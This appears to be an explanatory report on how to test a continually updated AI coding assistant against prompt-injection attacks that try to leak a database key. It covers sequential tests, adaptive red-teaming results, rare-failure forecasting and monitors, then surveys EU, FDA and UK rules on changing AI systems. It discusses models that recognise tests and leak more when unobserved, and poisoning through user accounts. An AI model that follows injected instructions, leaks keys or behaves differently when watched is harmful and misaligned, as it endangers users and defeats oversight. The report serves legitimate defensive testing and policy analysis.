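Suppose each attempt to extract the database key has the same chance p of success. The chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper limit on p, with 95 per cent confidence, of very nearly

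3/n

Monday's 1,000 failed comments therefore support a limit of 0.3 per cent. Supporting a limit of 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attempts with no leaks, or about 4,700 with one leak. The model security claim for the assistant amounts to one leak in 300,000 attempts, so testing it directly would take about 900,000 failed attempts on one version.

The rule assumes that testers draw a new attack from the same source for each attempt, and the limit applies to the average over that source. If testers try 30 comments 100 times each, they learn a lot about those comments but little about how the system would handle a new one.

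With an update every five hours, the provider has up to 144 versions to test in 30 days. If it tests each at 95 per cent confidence and every version is slightly over the limit, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁴⁴, or 99.9 per cent. To keep the overall chance of a wrong pass at 5 per cent, the provider can divide it equally, allowing each version a 0.035 per cent chance of wrongly passing. Each version then needs about 8,000 failed attempts instead of 3,000, or about 1.15 million for all 144 versions.

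Equal shares require knowing the number of updates in advance. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, avoid this by giving update number r a share proportional to 1/r². These shares add up to no more than the chosen total, however many updates follow. With a total of 5 per cent, the assistant's 144th version would need about 13,400 failed attempts.

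Sun and colleagues tried this on AI agents that analyse data, for example to decide whether a medicine reaches the bloodstream as a reference product does. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed one change to the agent in each of ten rounds. Before accepting a change, a validator ran the new version on freshly simulated studies in which the correct answer was no. Without this check, the rate of wrong yes answers reached 9.8 per cent for one agent and 18.3 per cent for the other, against a target of 5 per cent. With it, neither rate exceeded 4.5 per cent. The experiment involved no attackers, but leaks can be tracked in the same way.

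### Stopping a test early

The 3/n rule holds only if testers choose n beforehand, rather than stopping once the result looks clear. A version that leaks on 0.1 per cent of attempts has a 5 per cent chance of passing a 3,000-attempt test. Suppose testers who see one leak continue to 4,700 attempts and pass the version if they see no second leak. The chance of wrongly passing it rises to 7.7 per cent, and every further extension adds to it.

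A sequential test stays valid however often the testers look. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, describe such tests as bets. For the assistant, the tester could start with a stake of 1 and bet that the leak rate is 0.01 per cent, against the possibility that it is 0.1 per cent or more. After each attempt, the tester multiplies the stake by the probability of the result at the lower rate divided by its probability at the higher one:

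- no leak: 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009
- leak: 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1

If the true rate is 0.1 per cent or more, the stake doesn't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. The tester can check the stake after every attempt and pass the version as soon as it reaches 20. A version that never leaks passes after 3,327 attempts, and each leak adds about 2,560 more.

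Passing a good version this way takes slightly more attempts than the fixed test. No test with a 5 per cent error rate can pass a version after many fewer than 3,000 attempts, because a version right at the limit would then pass too often. The method saves attempts on bad versions. The tester can place a second bet, that the rate is 1 per cent and not 0.1 per cent or less, which multiplies its stake by 10 after each leak and by 0.991 after each attempt without one. Two leaks within the first 179 attempts are enough to fail the version. A version that leaks one time in ten typically fails after about 20 attempts.

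A similar bet can compare two versions of an agent. In ZayxShawn (2026), *PACE*, the old and new versions face the same problems, and the bet counts only problems that exactly one of them solves. The stake grows by half when the new version wins and shrinks by half when it loses, so eight wins in a row take it past 20. ZayxShawn tested this on small models with one real improvement hidden among many useless changes. Under the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score, 30 to 42 per cent of the accepted changes brought no real gain. The betting rule accepted only the real improvement. It limits the chance of error for each change, not for a whole series, but *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) combines such bets with a limit on total error, giving each successive change a smaller share of it.

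A program can check whether a key has left the machine, but a person may have to judge whether the assistant has written a hidden flaw into the code. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) have a language model judge every answer and people check a sample. A common approach sends people mainly the answers the judge is unsure about. This can work badly in a sequential test, because one confident mistake by the judge could outweigh everything else, so the tester has to keep the bets small. With this approach, the number of human checks increased as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3 to 99.9 per cent. The paper's proposed method checks confident judgements more often and needed fewer human checks in total.

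### When can a provider skip the full test?

If two versions of the system behave almost identically, testing both in full seems unnecessary. The provider could run a quick comparison after each update and repeat the full test only when the difference exceeds a set threshold.

*RADE* (2026) suggests comparing the kind of outcome each version produces, such as an answer, a refusal or an action. Let D be the share of requests on which the two versions differ. If a leak counts as its own kind of outcome, the leak rate can't have risen by more than D. But showing that D is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 comparisons without a difference, which is no less work than testing for leaks.

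A useful trigger therefore has to measure something that changes more visibly than the leak rate, such as the probability that the model begins a risky command. This saves money only if dangerous changes also show up in that measure, which the provider has to check. Random variation can also look like drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) first measures how much apparent drift is noise. When it finds no drift, it reports how large a change it could have missed. In its tests, a single overall score would have hidden a change concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour.

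Each new version should be compared with the last version that passed a full test. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) warns that small permitted declines otherwise add up. This could happen under Sangfor's release rule.

A provider should retest the system when a trigger condition is met, rather than rely on a fixed schedule. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of eight new releases from four families of open chat models, supports measuring again after each materially new release, but it didn't examine whether a fixed interval in months would be enough. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites cases in which models stayed stable for several training steps and then failed rapidly, so the provider should check the trigger condition at every update.

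Some changes would not set off any trigger. *TAME* (2026) describes the deletion of one of several overlapping rules. The measured rates stay the same because the remaining rules still cover what the deleted one did, and the loss appears only when someone replaces the underlying model.

Customers can run a simpler check to detect whether a provider has changed a model. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), a few short prompts were enough to detect a change, and hourly checks cost an average of $0.52 a year. The check doesn't show whether the model has become less secure, and it would report changes almost constantly for a product with a new checkpoint every five hours.

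### Testing the update rule

The provider can also test the procedure that produces the versions. It would run a copy of the assistant with simulated users, make a known share of their reactions malicious, apply a month of updates and measure the leak rate throughout. Ten accounts in a million would be a share of 0.001 per cent. Repeating the run with larger shares would show where the leak rate starts to rise. Kloft and Laskov used simulated attacks in a similar way to test their detector of malicious web traffic.

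In this test, each simulated month counts as one attempt. If none of 59 months produces a version over the limit, the provider can say with 95 per cent confidence that at most 5 per cent of such months would produce one. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes 299 such months. The test needs repeated runs because chance alone can make a large difference, as it did in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

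Even 59 simulated months would take about 8,500 updates. One update of Cursor's Composer uses billions of tokens, so Cursor would have to use a smaller model or shorter runs and hope that the results carry over to the deployed system. Real users are also hard to simulate, and their recorded reactions are to old versions of the model.

The result of testing the update process stays relevant across checkpoints until the provider changes the update rule or the base model, or users start behaving differently. Such a test can also expose a weakness to poisoning before an attacker exploits it, which tests of finished versions can't do.

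### Why fixed test sets mislead

A fixed set of attacks becomes less informative each time the provider uses it to choose an update. Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of a version that would pass the test perfectly by copying the right answer for every stored test case, but get all other cases wrong. The same problem occurs in milder form without any intent to cheat, because among many candidate updates, some will do well on a particular 1,000 comments by luck.

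Old attacks are still needed to check that repairs have lasted. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an agent proposed new rules for itself after failures, and the software around it replayed earlier cases before accepting each rule. The software rejected 383 rules because of these replays, and 211 of those had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged behaviour the system was supposed to protect. *RADE* recommends testing each update on a permanent set of test cases and a fresh one.

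Fresh attacks also have to come from someone who has studied the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tailored its attacks to each defence and used a large amount of computing power. Its programs proposed attacks, scored them, kept the best and used the results to write better ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

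Most of the defences failed over 90 per cent of the time. Spotlighting, which marks the untrusted text in a prompt so that the model won't follow instructions in it, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as few as 1 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks. But an adaptive search succeeded against both more than 95 per cent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant of four filters still failed 71 per cent of the time. On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them.

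These rates were measured after long optimisation against each target, so they don't give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Hundreds of people also had an advantage over one program. None of the 12 defences was a monitor that enforces fixed rules outside the model, so the results aren't evidence against designs like CaMeL. But they are strong evidence that a low success rate for a public set of attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence resists a determined attacker. Gray Swan's 2026 tests support this, since its automated attacker did far better against Opus 5 after more training.

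An adaptive attacker's attempts build on one another, so testers can't apply the 3/n rule to individual attempts, but they can apply it to whole campaigns by separate attackers. If each attacker has 200 hours, as in the claim for the assistant, showing that at most 1 per cent of campaigns succeed would take 299 campaigns with no successes. That would require about 60,000 hours of skilled work, or roughly 30 years for one person working full time. Automated attackers cost far less but, as the competition showed, they miss things that people find.

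The result still depends on how good the attackers are. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues prove that passing an adaptive audit certifies a system only if the auditor's method is guaranteed to eventually find a weak area if one exists. Otherwise, a pass shows only that this auditor didn't find one.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

After 3,000 attempts without a leak, the true leak rate could be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 5 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to narrow this range. A prompt that fails every time in a small test may still have some chance of working. Testers can estimate that chance by sampling many outputs or by computing the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

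Jones and colleagues found that the highest of these chances rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. When they plotted −log(−log p) for the most dangerous prompts against the logarithm of the number of prompts, the points lay close to a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten highest values and extended it.

For example, suppose the best of 100 hidden comments leaks the key with probability 10⁻⁶, and the best of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in comments, the best of 10,000 will work about 0.2 per cent of the time. An attacker with 100,000 comments would have one that works about 1.7 per cent of the time, though the testers may never have seen a leak.

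The forecasts were useful but rough. Jones and colleagues tested them on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across the test sizes, 72 per cent were within that range, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, which is the more dangerous mistake. A provider should therefore leave a margin of well over a factor of ten between the forecast and its limit. The method assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

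Later work has reduced the number of samples needed for the underlying measurements. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the unaltered model was to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. They also showed that testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most probable token, but 74 per cent of them at least once in 10,000 random samples.

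For a learning system, the most relevant method compares two checkpoints. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model before and after training on secure code. They typically saw no failures in 2,000 outputs from each version, so they couldn't tell whether the training had helped. They then pushed each token's probability in the opposite direction from the change made by training, until failures became common. From about 1,000 outputs of this altered model, they estimated the original failure rates. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate found by direct counting, for rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

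This method requires the full token probabilities of both checkpoints, which a provider has but most outsiders don't. It estimates only how often a specified failure occurs on given prompts, so testers still have to find the dangerous prompts.

### When the system learns from its own tests

An assistant that learns from all its users may also learn from its testers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that it could then learn to pass the tests instead of becoming safer. The provider can keep its own test sessions out of the training data and run each test on a disposable copy of the assistant's memory. It can't easily shield the assistant from attacks that customers try or that researchers publish. To detect this kind of learning, the provider can write new attacks of the same kind after each update. If the new attacks work far more often than the old ones, the assistant has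 probably learned to pass the tests.

A model that recognises tests is harder to evaluate. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and never leaks during those, but leaks 1 per cent of the time otherwise. The measured rate will be 0.1 per cent, a tenth of the rate that customers face. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

Testers can make the model less likely to detect a test by planting decoy keys in copies of real projects and spreading the attempts among ordinary requests. Each attempt should start from a fresh copy of the memory, since a memory containing a thousand similar comments would be an obvious clue. The model may still detect the test. A monitor outside the model is safer in this respect, because it applies the same rules whether or not the model detects a test.

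### Drift limits, logs and a look inside the model

The Oxford initiative proposes that deployed models stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and be re-tested automatically if they drift too far. It also proposes keeping detailed logs of what a model learned in use, and monitoring the internal mechanisms that produce refusals. Checking a few dozen internal features could take little enough computation to do at every update, and might give a warning before behaviour changes. The initiative acknowledges that none of these proposals is fully developed.

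It is hard to choose the distance for a drift limit, because the size of a change evidently doesn't show whether it is dangerous. *Safety Anchor* (2026) restored a model's harmful abilities while changing its internal representations less than ordinary harmless training did. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) fine-tuned three models that serve as safety filters. One drifted by 48.6 on an internal scale and its refusal rate fell from 85 per cent to zero, while another drifted by 46.0 and its refusal rate rose from 5 to 15 per cent.

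Measuring drift in a particular direction looks more promising. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B during harmless fine-tuning. At first the model's weights moved quickly in a direction associated with danger, while its safety score fell only from 5.0 to 4.0. Later the score collapsed to below 1.0. Both the movement in the weights and the first drop in the score gave warning of the collapse. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) also found that the internal direction linked to refusals shifts most early in training. Neither paper shows that monitoring such drift would work better than a good behavioural test on a new model, or how often it would raise false alarms.

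An internal check can also measure the wrong mechanism. Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests internally after they had stopped refusing them, so a provider that monitored only this ability would have missed the loss of refusals.

The monitors themselves go out of date. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) points out that safety classifiers that read a model's internal representations typically rely on those representations staying stable across updates. Statistical checks have the same weakness. When researchers replaced one model with a smaller one in *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), a check with a target error rate of 10 per cent erred 16.4 per cent of the time with the old calibration and 9.9 per cent after recalibration.

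Internal measures therefore help the provider decide when to test more, but the absence of an alert isn't enough evidence to skip a test. The case for keeping logs is stronger, because a provider that knows which reactions went into each update can retrain without a suspicious group of accounts and see whether the leak disappears. The logs also make the simulated months more realistic.

### A test protocol for the coding assistant

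The claim is that the key has at most a 1 per cent chance of leaking in June, over at most 3,000 readings of the attacker's text. Suppose the provider relies on both the model and an outside monitor to meet this limit. The model may try to send the key away in at most 0.1 per cent of readings, and the monitor may miss at most 1 in 300 of those tries. Together, these limits allow at most one leak per 300,000 readings on average, which keeps the chance of a leak over 3,000 readings within 1 per cent. The provider splits its 5 per cent allowance for error equally between the model and the monitor.

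1. Before June, the provider publishes the threat model, the limits and the stopping rules, so that nobody can adjust them to the results.
2. Testers treat the model as wholly hostile and try to get a decoy key past the monitor. About 1,100 varied tries without a leak support the limit of 1 in 300. They repeat this step whenever the monitor or its policy changes.
3. The provider freezes each new version with its memory and filters, and an automated attacker makes fresh attempts on it. The version goes into service when the stake in the sequential test reaches 5,760, which allows for 144 versions. This takes about 9,600 readings in which the model never tries to send the key, or 32 a minute for five hours. Each try adds about 2,560 readings. Until the new version passes, the old one stays in use.
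4. The provider reruns every attack that has ever worked. If one works again, it holds back the new version even if the stake is high enough.
5. Human attackers work throughout the month, with up to 200 hours each. They use ten accounts on a copy of the assistant that goes through the same updates, so that their poisoned reactions never reach customers. A drift alarm, internal or behavioural, sends them to the version that set it off.
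6. The provider keeps every version that it deploys. When anyone finds a promising attack within the threat model, testers rerun it up to 3,000 times on the saved version, with the monitor on.

The human attackers and the reruns are necessary because average rates from the automated attacker could hide one unusually effective comment. A version that fails step 3 doesn't refute the claim, because it never goes into service. An attack that needs access to the developer's machine doesn't refute it either, because the threat model rules that out.

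One leak past the monitor in a rerun does refute the claim. An attacker could have used the same comment in the same way. If the claim were true, 3,000 readings would produce a leak at most 1 per cent of the time, so with up to five reruns in the month, the chance of rejecting a true claim is at most 5 per cent.

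## How do existing rules approve a product that keeps changing?

The provider of the hypothetical coding assistant can test and release each version without outside approval. Makers of some other products need approval before release, and an update can invalidate it. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have addressed this problem in similar ways, by letting the original approval cover expected changes that the maker describes in advance.

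### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, places its most demanding requirements on "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and AI used for listed purposes in eight areas, such as employment, education and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, for example, but an assistant for ordinary programming probably isn't. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements.

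The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out two duties that matter for learning systems. Under the first, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it later learns from. For example, recruitment software that rarely shortlists older applicants will have few examples of older people succeeding in the job to learn from.

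The second duty is to make the system resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the article names data and model poisoning among the attacks to address, where appropriate, and that the measures must suit the risks.

An attacker who poisons a system through ordinary accounts can cause both problems at once. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as a matter of non-adversarial robustness, meaning changes that arise without an attack. But honest users' reactions to a poisoned version can also start such a loop. A provider that assigns bias to one team and attacks to another could miss the connection. The word "unauthorised" is also open to dispute, because the provider gave the attacker those accounts. The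 better reading is that permission to use a system doesn't include permission to corrupt it.

### When is a change "substantial"?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" (European Commission, *Article 43*). *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that this means a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

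Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and documented them. The explanatory text on the European Commission's *Recital 128* page adds that the first assessment must also have examined those changes.

Because a provider can't list next month's weights, it can only describe the update rule and set limits on how the resulting versions may behave. Schnurr similarly reads the exception as requiring learned changes to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. That gives providers a reason to define the limits broadly, since planning for more changes means fewer new assessments later. If an assessor accepted "any weights that our update rule produces" as a description of planned changes, the exception would cover almost everything.

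Schnurr gives several examples in which the answer is unclear. A retailer retrains its applicant-ranking software on the past year's applications, and the accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. Another retailer changes the scoring weights and the cut-off through the vendor's settings page, which changes the risks but not the code or training data. In a third case, the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer one.

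A planned change in one system can also damage another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The maker retrains the first system under a plan that the assessment covered. The estimates improve for elderly patients, but they now differ from those the second system was validated on, so it may miss warning signs. The retraining may not count as a substantial modification of either system.

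For general-purpose assistants, the Act's trigger is a change of use. A company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general language model becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model's weights have not changed. But the coding assistant could go through 144 new checkpoints in a month without triggering this provision, as long as it was still meant for ordinary programming.

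### Dates and missing standards

The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The main reasons given are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

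One of the standards still in preparation, EN 18282, covers the cybersecurity of AI systems. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the European draft in May and took comments until 15 July.

Systems on the market before the new dates get a grace period that lasts until a "significant change" to their design. The provider then has to meet all the high-risk requirements. The regulation's explanatory text doesn't specify whether retraining the weights counts as a change of design. If it doesn't, a system that entered the market before the new dates could keep learning for years without a first assessment.

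The new regulation also confirms a second way to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A high-risk system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. Draft guidance under that law, which Schnurr describes, provides a better trigger for security. Whether a software update is substantial depends on whether it opens new routes of attack, makes new attacks possible, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. A checkpoint that follows hidden comments more often than its predecessor meets the last criterion even if it has no new features, but the maker would have to measure this change.

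### The FDA's plan for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure. The maker of a medical device generally has to file a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the maker can instead have the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan, and later changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI.

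FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance describes the three parts of a plan:

1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the maker intends to make and how the device should perform after them.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the pass marks, which the maker sets beforehand.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

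A plan can cover both manual updates and automatic ones, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The guidance is not binding, so a maker can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

Suppose a company sells software that flags suspicious moles in photographs. Its plan might allow retraining on new photographs from the same type of camera. The protocol could require each new version to catch at least 95 per cent of melanomas in test pictures before it is released under the plan. The model would never have seen these pictures, which would come from several clinics that supplied no training data. The impact assessment would consider whether a better average might hide worse results for patients with dark skin. Software that diagnosed melanoma by itself, without a doctor, would in practice be a different device and would need a new submission.

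The FDA wants a plan to cover "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated", not every change a maker might think of. That wording comes from its 2024 draft guidance for devices in general, *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices*, as quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026.

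The law also prevents one kind of gradual decline. Many makers get a device onto the US market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has changed under a plan, they have to compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorised. Otherwise, each new device could be slightly worse than the last and still pass.

### What such a plan would look like for security

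The FDA's plan is about safety and effectiveness, so applying it to the coding assistant is an analogy. The planned changes could be new stored notes and new weights, as long as the weights are made from the same base model with the same update rule. The modification protocol could be the test protocol for the June claim. The impact assessment would estimate what ten malicious accounts could teach the model and how quickly the provider could restore an earlier version. The plan would not cover a new base model, a new tool or a new exception in the outside monitor's policy.

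The analogy is weakest at the pass mark. A test on representative patients remains informative until the patients or the cameras change, because a melanoma doesn't adapt to escape detection. Attackers change their methods in response to the system, so a pass mark that was hard to meet in 2026 may be too easy by 2028, even if the provider has followed its plan exactly. A security plan would therefore need an expiry date for the attacks used in testing as well as for the system's versions.

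It would also need a reviewer. The FDA examines a maker's pass marks before the device goes on sale, but the provider of the coding assistant would set its own without outside review.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The rules that deal most directly with attacks on AI are also the least binding. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. It uses "shall" for requirements a company must meet to follow the code and "should" for recommendations. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, turns the code into a European standard with almost the same wording. ETSI (2026) announced the standard in January, and national standards bodies had until 30 September to adopt it. The UK government has promised in its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) to update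 its own code to match.

Both documents recommend that developers treat a "major" update as a new version of the model and repeat the security testing, but neither defines "major". A provider could call each five-hour checkpoint minor, and the recommendation would never apply, however much the assistant had changed after a month.

A stricter provision may close this gap. Under it, developers "shall" ensure that all models they release to users have been security tested. If every checkpoint counts as a released model, developers have to test each one, even after a minor update. But the separate recommendation about major updates would then add little, which suggests that the drafters had occasional releases in mind.

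Under the firmest provision on learning, companies "shall" check and clean the data and inputs when they design a model, and again whenever they revise it in response to user feedback or continuous learning. This applies even to small updates and addresses the route an attacker would use to poison the model. It doesn't replace testing the finished version, because much of the harmless training data that weakened models' refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments would have passed any such check.

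The code also recommends watching for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour that could affect security, and being able to restore a known good state. This advice is sensible but, like Vassilev's call for constant testing and repair, it isn't quantified.

### The rules side by side

The table shows how far each set of rules supplies three parts of a security claim, along with a trigger for new tests.

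| | EU AI Act | FDA plan | UK code and ETSI standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable limit | No figure for attacks; the provider sets the range of planned changes | Pass marks that the maker proposes and the FDA reviews | None |
| Period | None for the exception on learned changes | Tied to each planned change, not to a length of time | None; regular reviews |
| Attacker | Unauthorised third parties; names types of attack but no budget | Not the purpose of the plan | Names types of attack; the company writes the threat model |
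| Trigger for new tests | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Every planned change; a new submission for significant changes outside the plan | A major update (recommended) |

The FDA's plan comes closest to a testable claim, but it isn't designed for attackers. The rules designed for attackers don't specify how much attacker success is acceptable. The EU's exception doesn't prevent a provider from setting its own limit. The provider could define its planned changes as those that keep the chance of a leak below 1 per cent a month against a stated attacker. An assessor could then check that claim, but a competitor with a vaguer description might win approval more easily.

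### Too strict or too loose?

Schnurr worries mainly that regulators will read "substantial modification" so broadly that companies stop improving their systems to avoid a new assessment. The paper appeared in a series that Apple, Booking.com, Microsoft and other companies supported or contributed to, although the views are Schnurr's own. EU lawmakers partly agree about the burden of compliance, and acknowledged in the July regulation that it had turned out to be greater than expected.

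Delay also weakens security, because an attack that works today keeps working until the repair is approved. EU product guidance reduces the delay by letting a maker skip tests on aspects of a product that a modification didn't affect. That works for a machine with a new motor, but when an update adjusts all of a model's weights, the provider can't easily show that any aspect is unaffected.

In the UK, 80 per cent of respondents to a consultation supported the government's plan for a code and a standard. According to the *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI*, they also asked for more detail on how to follow the code and doubted whether enough people had the skills to do it.

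Other critics find the EU's checks too weak. In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and a colleague criticise the Act's reliance on procedures from other EU product laws. They say that, as a result, its risk classification doesn't adequately account for AI-specific dangers, and several of the procedures may be unsuitable for assessing AI systems.

Schnurr also sees a risk in being too permissive, because many small updates could together amount to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check, weighing it against the extra work for companies. If a system updated every five hours, an annual check would come after about 1,750 versions. Comparing every new version with the last fully assessed one would catch a gradual decline much sooner.
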